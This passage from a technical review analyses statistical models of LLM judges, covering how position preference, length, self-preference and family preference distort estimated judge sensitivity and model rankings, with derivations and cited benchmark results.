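where σ again turns log-odds into a probability. A model without a position effect has to explain this average by quality alone. The sensitivity it finds for closely matched answers is the rate at which the log-odds of *m* rise with *x* at *x* = 0:

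1. At *x* = 0, the two probabilities are *p* = σ(*b*) and 1 − *p*, so *m* is one half.
2. The curve σ has the same slope at *b* and −*b*, namely *p*(1 − *p*). The average *m* therefore rises by *a* × *p*(1 − *p*) per unit of quality.
3. Near a probability of one half, log-odds change four times as fast as the probability, so the log-odds of *m* rise by 4*ap*(1 − *p*).
4. Let *D* be the judge's net first-slot preference, the probability of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of choosing the second. Then *D* = 2*p* − 1, and 4*p*(1 − *p*) equals 1 − *D*².

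The result is

apparent sensitivity = *a*(1 − *D*²)

A judge that chooses the first of two equally good answers 90 percent of the time has a *D* of 0.8, so its measured sensitivity is 1 − *D*², or 36 percent, of its true sensitivity. If its true sensitivity is 1 and one answer is better by 0.5, it prefers that answer 93.7 percent of the time when it comes first and 15.5 percent when it comes second. The average is 54.6 percent, or log-odds of 0.18. A judge with the same sensitivity and no position effect would prefer the better answer 62.2 percent of the time, or log-odds of 0.5.

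| First of two equal answers wins | Position effect | *D* | Sensitivity that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.2 | 96% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 4% |

A strong position effect pushes both probabilities towards the flat ends of the curve, where a difference in quality hardly changes them. The loss in estimated sensitivity is smaller for unequal answers, because quality then outweighs position more often. Liu and colleagues prove that, with balanced orders and known quality scores, a fit without a position effect always underestimates sensitivity, whatever the quality gaps, although the estimate stays above zero. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. Leaving a predictor out of a logistic regression can shrink the coefficient of another predictor even when the two are unrelated.

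### What averaging over both orders repairs

The usual remedy for position preference is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) proposed scoring each answer in both positions, and Qian and colleagues average a judge's two probabilities before fitting BT-σ.

Averaging over both orders removes the direction of the bias. Two equally good answers each win 50 percent of the time, and the better of two unequal answers always wins more than 50 percent. A single judge shown every pair equally often in both orders will therefore rank the items correctly in the long run. But averaging does not restore the lost sensitivity, because the derivation above already assumed balanced orders. Choosing each order by a coin toss gives the same expected average and therefore the same loss.

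The loss comes from averaging probabilities. Averaging log-odds would cancel the position effect exactly, since *ax* + *b* and *ax* − *b* average to *ax*. In the example, the log-odds are 2.70 and −1.70, and their average is the correct 0.5. A single verdict has no log-odds to average, so an evaluator who has only verdicts has to record the display order and include a position effect in the model.

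For closely matched answers, the lower figure accurately describes the averaged verdicts, which respond to quality only 36 percent as strongly. But it doesn't measure the judge's ability to recognize quality. In BT-σ, where a larger σ is supposed to mean a less reliable judge, a judge with a true σ of 1 and a *D* of 0.8 would appear to have a σ of about 2.8.

Averaging causes a related problem when judges mark items one at a time. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in a shared context, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0 percent of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6 percent of those that followed an acceptance. Li and Ding prove that average acceptance rates identify the best proposal under a mild condition, but can rank two groups in the wrong order. Even without an order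 effect, two proposals of quality 1 have an average acceptance rate of 73 percent, while a pair with qualities of 3 and −1 has the same average quality but a rate of 61 percent.

Averaging helps some judges more than others. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined judges that pick a score from a list and tend to favor certain positions in it. Rotating the list so that each score appeared equally often in every position detectably improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests. Those eight involved the judges with the strongest position preferences. The other four tests were inconclusive.

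Position preference distorts estimates more when presentation orders are unbalanced. With balanced orders, a small position effect causes an error proportional to its square. With unbalanced orders, the error can be proportional to the effect itself, and the quality scores can shift as well. In one calculation by Liu and colleagues, a judge has a sensitivity of 1 and a position effect of 1, and the better answer comes first in 40 percent of comparisons. Fitting a model that ignores the position effect gives a sensitivity of 0.53, whereas the formula for balanced orders gives 0.79. Showing the better answer first more often would raise the estimate instead. Equal totals of first and second appearances don't prevent this error, because the orders must be balanced for each judge and each comparison.

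### Position, length and family in one model

OSCAR adds three biases to the judge-aware model. If judge *k* reads an answer from model *i* first and one from model *j* second, the log-odds that it prefers the first are

*a*ₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ) + *b*ₖ + φₖ*L* + *f*ₖ*F*

Every judge has its own sensitivity *a*, position effect *b*, length coefficient φ and family coefficient *f*. *L* is the log ratio of the two answers' lengths in characters, divided by its standard deviation. *F* is 1 if only the first answer comes from the judge's model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half a win for each answer.

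The scores sum to zero, and one reference judge has a sensitivity of 1. Liu and colleagues multiply each sensitivity by the typical size of the scores so that they can compare sensitivities between fits whose scores have different spreads. They also run a rank check like the one described earlier. Some panels do not separate family preference from quality, as the next section explains.

### Why verdicts on one prompt belong together

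Verdicts on the same prompt are not independent. If a weak model writes one excellent answer, most of the judges will prefer it, and a method that treats their verdicts as independent will be too confident. In the extreme case where five judges always agree on each prompt, 1,000 verdicts provide only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the intervals should be 2.2 times as wide. The problem is serious for MT-Bench, where 9,706 verdicts cover only 80 prompts.

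Liu and colleagues therefore treat the prompt as the unit of evidence. For each prompt, they add up every verdict's contribution to the slope of the model's loss, then calculate the standard errors from how much these totals vary between prompts. The resulting intervals are for the probability that a judge of average sensitivity, with no position, length or family bias, prefers one model to another.

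The test of the intervals used simulated verdicts from five judges on eight models, with position effects between −0.7 and 1.0. The more verbose model's answer came first in 85 percent of prompts, so display order and length were correlated.

| Fit | Standard errors | True value inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | By prompt | 94.4–95.2% |
| OSCAR | Verdicts treated as independent | 82.8–84.1% |
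| Sensitivity only | By prompt | 36.3–55.3% |

The ranges are for samples of 1,000 to 10,000 verdicts. Coverage fell as the sample grew for the fit without bias terms, as it did for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in Xu and colleagues' simulations. Grouping by prompt corrects an interval's width but does not change its center.

With 10,000 verdicts, OSCAR identified the best model in 96 of 100 simulations, compared with 12 for a fit that corrected only for length. Correcting for length was the best single adjustment for ranking the models because display order was linked to length. The simulations used OSCAR's own equation to generate the verdicts, so they show that the method works when its assumptions hold.

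### The test of the formula

Because the true sensitivities of real judges are unknown, Liu and colleagues tested whether the estimated sensitivity changes by the predicted factor when the statistical model includes position. They used Xu and colleagues' collection, which has 990 questions, each comparing a different pair of the 45 models.

The study used 594 questions to estimate each judge's position effect from answers the judge had seen in both orders, and then to estimate the models' quality scores. It kept these estimates fixed and used 198 other questions to fit every judge's sensitivity twice, with and without the position effect. Including the effect raised the sensitivity of 14 of the 15 judges that could be analyzed, though the 95 percent interval for the increase excluded zero for only six. The sensitivity of Llama 4 Scout, which favors the second answer, rose from 0.36 to 0.67,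 and that of Gemma 3n rose from 0.29 to 0.61. The logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios correlated at 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 1.03 times the predicted ones.

This agreement shows that the approximation works for these orders and quality gaps, but not that the higher sensitivity is the true one. Both fits use the same verdicts, and the prediction uses the same position effect as the second fit. If the orders are balanced and the quality gaps are small, the equations force the ratio of the two sensitivities to be close to 1 − *D*², whatever the judge's verdicts were.

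The test also leaves out three judges with position preferences so strong that one of their two estimates was zero. The formula predicts the largest losses for these judges, with *D* between 0.90 and 0.94. Including position in the model raised GLM 4.5 Air's sensitivity from 0 to 0.11, but lowered Mixtral's from 0.03 to 0 and that of the Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs from 0.10 to 0. So the correction explains why the Llama model's verdicts looked like noise, but gives no evidence that it can recognize quality.

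Across the 15 judges, the sensitivity estimated by averaging matched pairs of verdicts was a median of 93 percent of the position model's estimate. The reduction was small for most judges, but the figure was only 54 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 71 percent for Gemma 3n.

### Predicting new verdicts

Predicting verdicts on new prompts is a stronger test, because the model was not fitted to those verdicts. The table gives the log loss, which is lower for better predictions. Always predicting 50 percent gives 0.693.

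| Data set | Sensitivity only | Sensitivity and position | OSCAR | All biases, equal sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' collection | 0.623 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.488 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.437 | 0.436 | 0.450 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.529 | 0.522 | 0.537 |

Adding position gave the 14 to 23 percent reduction mentioned earlier. Also adding length and family made a clear further difference only on Chatbot Arena. The last column shows that a model with the three biases but equal sensitivities predicts far better than one with separate sensitivities and no biases. Estimating separate sensitivities still helps once the biases are included, but by no more than about 3 percent.

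Much of the gain comes from predicting which position a judge will choose. This is evidence of position effects, but it does not show whether the correction produces a better ranking of the models.

### Which judges to drop and which model to put first

Developers may use estimated sensitivity to choose their judges. For high-stakes evaluations, Xu and colleagues recommend judges whose sensitivity is high on several data sets. If a developer drops the three least sensitive judges from each panel, including position in the estimate changes one of the three on Xu and colleagues' collection, one on UltraFeedback, two on MT-Bench and none on Chatbot Arena. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral moves from 19th to 15th of 20 judges, and its rescaled sensitivity rises from 0.01 to 0.60. Its corrected sensitivity is zero on the other collection, which is a reason to distrust such a large increase.

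The correction also changed the top of the MT-Bench ranking. With sensitivity alone, Anthropic's Claude v1 came first and GPT-4 second. Adding position reversed them, and the order of all six models then matched a ranking from 1,689 human votes on the same answers. But only those two models changed places, so the better match could easily be luck.

The individual votes provide somewhat better evidence. Liu and colleagues used each set of quality scores to predict human votes on prompts they had held out when converting scores into probabilities. Including position lowered the log loss from 0.569 to 0.560, and the interval for the improvement excludes zero (0.002 to 0.014). The gain is only 1.5 percent, and adding length and family did not increase it. The check covered six models from 2023, so it provides little evidence about whether the correction would improve a leaderboard of many closely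 matched models.

### When a judge almost always chooses one side

Adding a position effect to the model cannot recover information that a judge's verdicts do not contain. Among closely matched answers, a verdict's information about sensitivity is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the judge chooses the first answer. A judge that chooses the first answer 99 percent of the time therefore needs about 25 times as many verdicts as an unbiased one for an equally precise estimate. Most of its verdicts only confirm that it prefers the first position, so the estimate depends heavily on the few in which it chooses the second answer. Dropping such a judge may still be sensible, because its verdicts provide little information even if it can recognize quality.

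The size of the correction also depends on how position influences the judge. In OSCAR, position adds a constant to the log-odds, whereas in the model of Bugakova and colleagues, a worker sometimes ignores the content. Suppose a judge chooses the first answer regardless of content in 80 percent of comparisons and judges quality in the rest. It also has a *D* of 0.8, but averaging both orders leaves a fraction 1 − *D* of its sensitivity, or 20 percent, compared with 36 percent under OSCAR. An apparent sensitivity of 0.36 would mean a true sensitivity of 1 under OSCAR and 1.8 under the other model. As with label flipping, pairs with a very large quality gap could show which model is right.

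Xu and colleagues may have made position preferences stronger than necessary by telling the judges to give a verdict without any explanation or reasoning. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* had recommended asking for the explanation first so that it can inform the verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked judges for a short explanation before the verdict, and the five language models from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. For such judges, the loss of sensitivity would be negligible.

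In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the strongest preference of any judge for the summary shown second. Of the 908 pairs where order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language-model judges, but all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. With these models, an evaluator could average the log-odds from the two orders instead of the probabilities, which would remove a constant position effect without losing sensitivity.

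## Self-preference when models judge one another

Self-preference is harder to separate from answer quality than position preference is, because an evaluator can swap the order of two answers but cannot change which model wrote them. A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which answer. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4 percent of its competitors' answers, and Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own above only 18.8 percent. But the full panel also ranked Opus first and Qwen last. Both models ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, Opus by 0.97 places and Qwen by 0.32.

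### From two models to three

The items here are whole models, and the same models act as judges. In the cross-evaluation model, each judge *k* has a self-preference *g*, and the log-odds that it prefers model *i* to model *j* are

*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *g*ₖ if the judge is model *i*

*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *g*ₖ if the judge is model *j*

*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ if the judge is neither

This assumes that the judges are equally sensitive and that the evaluator has already removed any position effect.

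Suppose models A and B judge each other. Judge A prefers A's answers with log-odds of 0.9 (71 percent of the time), and judge B prefers A's answers with log-odds of −0.5 (38 percent). This gives two equations:

A's lead over B + A's self-preference = 0.9

A's lead over B − B's self-preference = −0.5

With three unknowns, the verdicts determine only the total self-preference, 1.4. A is better by 0.9 if judge A is unbiased, and B is better by 0.5 if judge B is unbiased. Averaging the two verdicts puts A ahead by 0.2, which is correct only if both judges have the same self-preference.

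Now let a third model, C, compete and judge too. The table shows the log-odds.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Judge B | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Judge C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Each pair now has a judge that wrote neither answer. Judge C puts A ahead of B by 0.5, so A's self-preference is 0.4 and B's is 1.0. Judge A puts B ahead of C by 0.3, but judge C puts B ahead by only 0.1, so C's self-preference is 0.2.

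We can't detect judge A's bias from its verdicts alone, because they would fit perfectly if A were unbiased and 0.4 better than it really is. Judge B puts A ahead of C by 0.8 and judge A puts B ahead of C by 0.3, so A must be ahead of B by 0.5. This calculation doesn't require C to judge.

These estimates assume that third-party judges are neutral. Suppose judge C favors A's style and adds 0.3 to A's log-odds against B. The calculation then gives A a self-preference of 0.1 and B one of 1.3. The evaluator could notice the error, because the A–B and B–C gaps measured by third-party judges would no longer sum to the A–C gap. But if judge B also added 0.3 to A's log-odds against C, the gaps would be consistent again, and the verdicts would be the same as if A were better by 0.3.

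### Two families and an outside judge

Models from the same developer may favor each other, so a third model from the same family as A or B may not be a neutral judge. Liu and colleagues prove that family preference cannot be separated from quality when all the judges and candidates come from two families.

Their example has one candidate and one judge from each of two families, X and Y. If both candidates have a score of 0 and neither judge is biased, each judge picks each candidate half the time. The same happens if X's candidate has a score of 1/2 and Y's has a score of −1/2, but judge X penalizes its own family by 1 and judge Y favors its own by 1, because each judge's bias cancels the quality gap of 1. With those scores, an unbiased judge would pick X's candidate 73 percent of the time.

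Adding more models from X and Y would not help separate quality from family preference. If we raise the quality of every X model by any amount, lower the family preference of X's judges by that amount, and raise the family preference of Y's judges by that amount, the predictions stay the same. If the judges differ in sensitivity, each judge's adjustment is multiplied by its sensitivity.

Adding a judge from a family with no candidate distinguishes the two cases. With a sensitivity of 1, this judge would pick X's candidate half the time in the first case and 73 percent of the time in the second. If the judge's sensitivity is unknown, the evaluator also needs its verdicts on two candidates of unequal quality from the same family, where family preference cancels. The same-family estimate on MT-Bench discussed earlier may have used judges from only one family.

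Assuming that every judge prefers its own model family to the same degree would also solve the problem. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, uses one same-family term for all judges, alongside separate terms for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. But the preference can vary widely between judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) allowed each of ten judges its own effect and found no significant self-preference on average, but the effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 across judges.

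### When every judge has its own favorites

We could try to drop the neutrality assumption by giving each judge a separate affinity *u* for every model. The log-odds would then be

(*s*ᵢ + *u*ₖᵢ) − (*s*ⱼ + *u*ₖⱼ)

Adding 1 to model A's quality and subtracting 1 from every judge's affinity for A changes no prediction, so the affinities are never identifiable, however many judges there are. An evaluator can require the affinities for each model to average zero across the judges, but quality then means the panel's average opinion of the model.

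Awuni and colleagues apply a rule of this kind to their four families, comparing the support a family's answers receive from its own judge with the support they receive from the other three. Qwen's answers received 62.0 percent from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the others, while Yi's received 49.7 percent from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the others, a lift of 7.6 points for both. Answer quality distorts the measure described at the start, which gave 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi.

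These lifts still somewhat overstate a judge's own favoritism, because a judge that gives its own family more wins must give the others fewer. If judges are neutral between other families, only about 1.3 points of Llama's 3.4-point lift come from the Llama judge, and the rest come from the other judges favoring their own families. The three-model calculation avoids this problem because it takes each quality gap from a judge that wrote neither answer.

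Differences in quality, as judged by people, did not explain the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On answers with human labels, adding those labels to the regression changed the same-family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. Familiar wording may explain more of the preference. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116 in the full data. However, more predictable text may also be better, so this does not show that familiarity causes the bias.

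### Ranks and scores from current models

Ansari and colleagues' results show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Judge | Competitors ranked below its own answer | Places above outside judges' ranking | Points above outside judges' score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
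| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher. A strict grader can do both, because strictness lowers its scores without changing its rankings. Rankings can also mislead, because moving one answer up moves others down. If the judges promote their own answers by about one place on average and push the other seven down evenly, a neutral judge would appear to favor itself by about 0.15 places. This distortion could account for much of the smallest effect in the table but very little of Sol's.

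Self-preference averaged 1.22 places across all eight judges. Ansari and colleagues found that removing the scoring rubric hardly changed it, and that showing the authors' names reduced it by only 0.09. The physicians' review was still incomplete, so the study cannot show whether Sol or the rest of the panel was closer to the right ranking.

Scores can also work if the evaluator corrects for how harshly each judge grades. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, takes the gap between a judge's score for itself and its scores for other models, then subtracts the same gap in the other judges' scores. By this measure, Sol favored itself by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, large raw differences mostly reflected the quality of each developer's models. After the researchers subtracted the other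 judges' scores for the same answers, only the Google judge clearly favored its own developer's models.

### Using human scores as the reference

*Play Favorites* replaces the neutral third party with people. Its regression assumes that a judge's score for an answer is

*a* × human score − *c* + *g* (if the answer is its own) + *f* (if it comes from another model in its family) + noise

where *a* and *c* are the judge's stretch and severity, *g* is its self-preference and *f* is its family preference. The full model also has a constant for each quality dimension. If *a* is 0.8, *c* is 0 and *g* is 0.25, two answers with a human score of 0.5 get 0.65 if the judge wrote them and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

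Nine models answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and requests for summaries, producing 5,364 completions. Three trained annotators rated each completion on six dimensions, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The nine models then judged the same completions.

Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, unlike the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3 8B had a negative estimate, with a 90 percent interval that excluded zero. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, comparable to a score difference of 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but large enough to reorder closely matched models. With nine judges and 90 percent intervals, we would expect about one false positive even if no judge were biased.

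The human scores are a weak point. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged only 0.28, ranging from 0.14 for logical robustness to 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. All three annotators agreed 81 percent of the time, but chance agreement is common when most ratings fall in the same category.

Random errors in the reference do not simply cancel out. Let *R* be the share of the variation in the human scores that reflects true quality, and let Δ be the average amount by which a judge's own answers are truly better than the others. The regression estimates the stretch as *aR* instead of *a*, so it explains too little of the judge's higher scores for its own answers and attributes the rest to self-preference:

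estimated *g* = *g* + *a*(1 − *R*)Δ

If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rating, the average of three ratings has a reliability *R* of about 0.54. With *a* at 0.8 and Δ at 0.05, an unbiased judge would appear to have a self-preference of 0.018, about the size of the effects in the study. A model with worse answers than the others would appear biased against itself.

The evidence partly fits this explanation. When the researchers removed the two weakest models, which reduces Δ for every remaining model, all the self-preference estimates fell slightly, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant. The results were also similar when the researchers used other language models' ratings as the reference. Reference error may therefore have inflated the estimates without producing all of them.

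Differences in taste between judges and people can bias the estimate in either direction. If a judge likes long answers more than people do but writes short ones itself, the regression may miss its self-preference. To correct for this, *PRIMEAPE* measures how much more a judge favors a related model than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. The subtraction would cancel a preference for length that all the judges share.

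### Votes for wrong answers

Some studies measure self-preference by counting how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong and the alternative is right. But a model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to judge solutions to it, so it may vote for wrong answers regardless of which model wrote them.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for self-preference with an *evaluator-quality baseline*. They keep the question and the better answer, but replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. They measure self-preference as the difference between the judge's probabilities of voting for the two wrong answers. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that a separate reference judge or panel preferred the other answer.

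On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0 percent and other models' wrong answers 42.7 percent, a difference of 19.3 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 35.5 and 35.2 percent, almost no difference. GPT-4 favored other models' inferior news summaries over its own by 18 points.

Across 37,448 pairs, the baseline accounted for 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference. About half of the experiments no longer showed a significant effect. The remaining 10.4 percent is an average in which negative results like GPT-4's offset positive ones, so it does not mean every judge has a small bias. Several of the larger Qwen models kept a clear preference for their own answers even on mathematics and code.

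The comparison assumes that the two wrong answers are equally convincing. This assumption would fail if a judge's own answer contained a subtle error while the other model's answer was obviously absurd. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and again using only models of similar overall accuracy. Both versions gave consistent results, though with larger standard errors.

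It is also unclear whether self-preference should include favoring answers that share the judge's mistakes. A judge that scores a mistake as correct will favor it in any answer, and the baseline counts this as poor judgment. But the judge's own answers are the most likely to contain such mistakes, so the judge can gain an undeserved advantage on a leaderboard even when the baseline shows no self-preference.

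### The DBG score

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge with a panel of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel's majority gives them.

In one comparison, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3 percent against Llama 3.1 70B's, while Llama gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 50.0 percent. From these two figures we can tell only that the judges' self-preferences add up to 2.3 points. The panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5 percent, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 and Llama's is 4.5.

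This division is right only if the panel's own biases are small or cancel out. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, and the overall win rates were close (66 and 63 percent). The score also depends on the opponent. A self-preference of 0.4 in log-odds adds 10 percentage points when the answers are equally good, but only 1.5 when the judge's own answers are better by 3 in log-odds.

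A bigger problem is that the score treats insensitivity as bias. Suppose a judge tosses a coin and its answers deserve to win 8.3 percent of comparisons. It gives them 50 percent, so its DBG score is 41.7 even though it has no preference for its own work. Qwen 2.5 0.5B had exactly this score against Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval's instructions. Roytburg and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with their baseline:

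| Judge | DBG score (points) | Excess votes for its own inferior answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 41.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.6 | 11.9 |

The smallest model gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 49.8 percent, and gave other models' inferior answers almost the same probability. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference, but the baseline puts these three models in the opposite order. The two columns cover different questions, because the baseline uses only those on which the panel preferred Llama's answer. On the full set, the times a judge wrongly votes for itself can offset the times it fails to recognize its own better answer, which may be why the two larger models have DBG scores close to zero.

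## Biases a panel shares and what human labels add

Comparing judges with one another can expose a bias that only some of them have, but not one that they all have to the same degree. In the table, two judges score four answers, and both give long answers too much credit.

| Answer | Length | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Short | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
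| X | Long | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Y | Short | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Z | Long | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Judge 1 adds 0.6 to each long answer and judge 2 adds 1.4. With enough verdicts, an evaluator can work out each judge's scores up to a constant, and so can tell that judge 2 gives long answers 0.8 more credit than judge 1 does. But the verdicts fit equally well if judge 1 takes 0.4 off long answers, judge 2 adds 0.4, and X and Z are each 1.0 better than the table shows, which would make X as good as W.

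The argument about judges' affinities for particular models applies to any bias. Suppose judge *k*'s score for item *i* is *s*ᵢ + βₖᵢ, the item's quality plus the judge's bias towards it. Adding any number δᵢ to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's bias changes no score, and therefore no verdict's probability. Setting δᵢ to the judges' average bias towards item *i* moves all of the shared bias into quality.

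Only the differences between judges' biases are identifiable. Subtracting one judge's score for an item from another's cancels the item's quality and leaves βₖᵢ − βₗᵢ, apart from a constant for each pair of judges. Moving δᵢ does not change this difference.

This limit does not apply to position effects, because display order varies between comparisons. The three-model calculation for self-preference avoids it only under the assumption that outside judges are neutral.

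### Splitting scores into consensus and disagreement

Yu and colleagues developed Heterogeneous Judge-Aware (HJA) ranking to describe disagreements that differences in sensitivity cannot explain. In its simplest form, judge *k*'s score for item *i* is

γₖμᵢ + *u*ₖ*v*ᵢ

Here μ is the item's consensus score and γ is the judge's sensitivity to the consensus. The second term represents a pattern of disagreement, where *v* is the item's place in the pattern and *u* is how strongly the judge follows it. A model with several patterns has one such term for each. Without the second term, this is the sensitivity model from earlier, except that HJA allows negative sensitivities.

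In one example, three judges compare three pieces of code. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. Judge 1 is a coding expert and the other two are generalists.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 (expert) | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Judges 2 and 3 (generalists) | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Consensus μ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Pattern *v* (rescaled) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

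The expert prefers A to B 62 percent of the time, and each generalist does 15 percent of the time. A wins 31 percent of the pooled verdicts, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit ranks the broken code first. Adding sensitivities doesn't help, because judges with positive sensitivities must all agree on the order. HJA fits all nine scores exactly. In that fit, every judge has a sensitivity of 1, the expert follows the pattern with *u* = 1, and each generalist goes against it with *u* = −0.5.

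However, HJA's consensus also puts B first. HJA does show that judge 1 disagrees, and in what way. The evaluator must still know that judge 1 is the expert, because the same scores could come from one judge biased toward terse code and two competent judges.

Yu and colleagues require the sensitivities to average 1 and each pattern's *u* values to average 0 across the judges, so averaging the equation over the judges leaves only μ. The consensus μ is therefore the panel's average, and it includes any bias the judges share. Strong preferences also count for more than weak ones. A generalist prefers B by 1.75 and an expert prefers A by only 0.5, so B would still lead on a panel of three experts and one generalist.

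### When the split is unique, and how well it predicts

The split is unique under three conditions, except that the signs of *u* and *v* can always be reversed together. Each judge's own comparison graph must be connected, as noted earlier. The average scores must not all be equal, or there is no consensus to measure sensitivity against. The patterns must differ in strength, because two equally strong patterns could be combined into two others that fit just as well.

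The number of patterns can be at most the number of judges minus one or the number of items minus two, whichever is smaller, so eight judges and six models allow at most four. An evaluator can choose the number by fitting the data with different numbers of patterns, including zero, and checking which fit best predicts comparisons that were left out. Yu and colleagues also show that some judges' graphs can be disconnected, as long as the pooled graph is connected and the limited number of patterns removes the remaining freedom.

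They tested HJA on four sets of verdicts. The table shows how often each model predicted verdicts left out of the fit. It also shows the results of a stress test that added a source that had a fixed preference for one group of models and supplied about as many comparisons as the whole panel. The stress-test figures are correlations between a method's rankings before and after the addition.

| Data set | HJA: verdicts predicted | Sensitivity only: verdicts predicted | HJA: stress test | Sensitivity only: stress test |
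|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 65% | 58% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| MT-Bench | 76% | 70% | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| UltraFeedback | 70% | 62% | 0.62 | −0.27 |
| Xu and colleagues' collection | 62% | 61% | −0.33 | −0.33 |

On the three public data sets, the advantage in prediction grew to between 10 and 14 points for the most closely matched pairs. This is good evidence that judges disagree in patterned ways. It doesn't show that the consensus is closer to true quality, because the model was predicting the judges' own verdicts. The stress test shows how easily one strongly biased source can distort the consensus. On the public data, HJA's rankings changed less than the sensitivity model's but still changed greatly, and on Xu and colleagues' collection both methods' rankings partly reversed. Yu and colleagues warn that severe coordinated bias can affect the consensus.

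HJA is more useful for finding judges that need a closer look. On Chatbot Arena, GLM 4.5 Air had unusually high sensitivity and unusually large disagreements with the consensus. The high sensitivity alone might have looked like good judgment. Yu and colleagues likewise treat apparent favoritism towards a model family as a hypothesis to test.

### Making the judges agree

Some methods use the judges' consensus to correct individual judges. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss, by more when the result is more surprising. It trains a small neural network to adjust how much each comparison counts and to replace the plain verdict with a softer one. The network's inputs describe the two answers and how closely each resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It is trained to match the average of all the judges' ordinary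 Elo ratings, so it needs no human labels.

Ten models served as both judges and candidates. On 100 new prompts, the standard deviation of a model's ratings across judges fell from 194 to 71 points, or by 63.4 percent. This drop alone is weak evidence of improvement, because shrinking every rating two thirds of the way towards the overall average would reduce the spread more without changing any judge's ranking.

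The human labels for the same prompts are much more informative, especially in a version of the network that could not see the judge's own answer:

| Method | Spread between judges | Average correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo, one judge at a time | 194.0 | 0.651 |
| UDA | 71.0 | 0.812 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer | 65.6 | 0.510 |
| Average of the ten judges' ordinary ratings | Not applicable | 0.89 |

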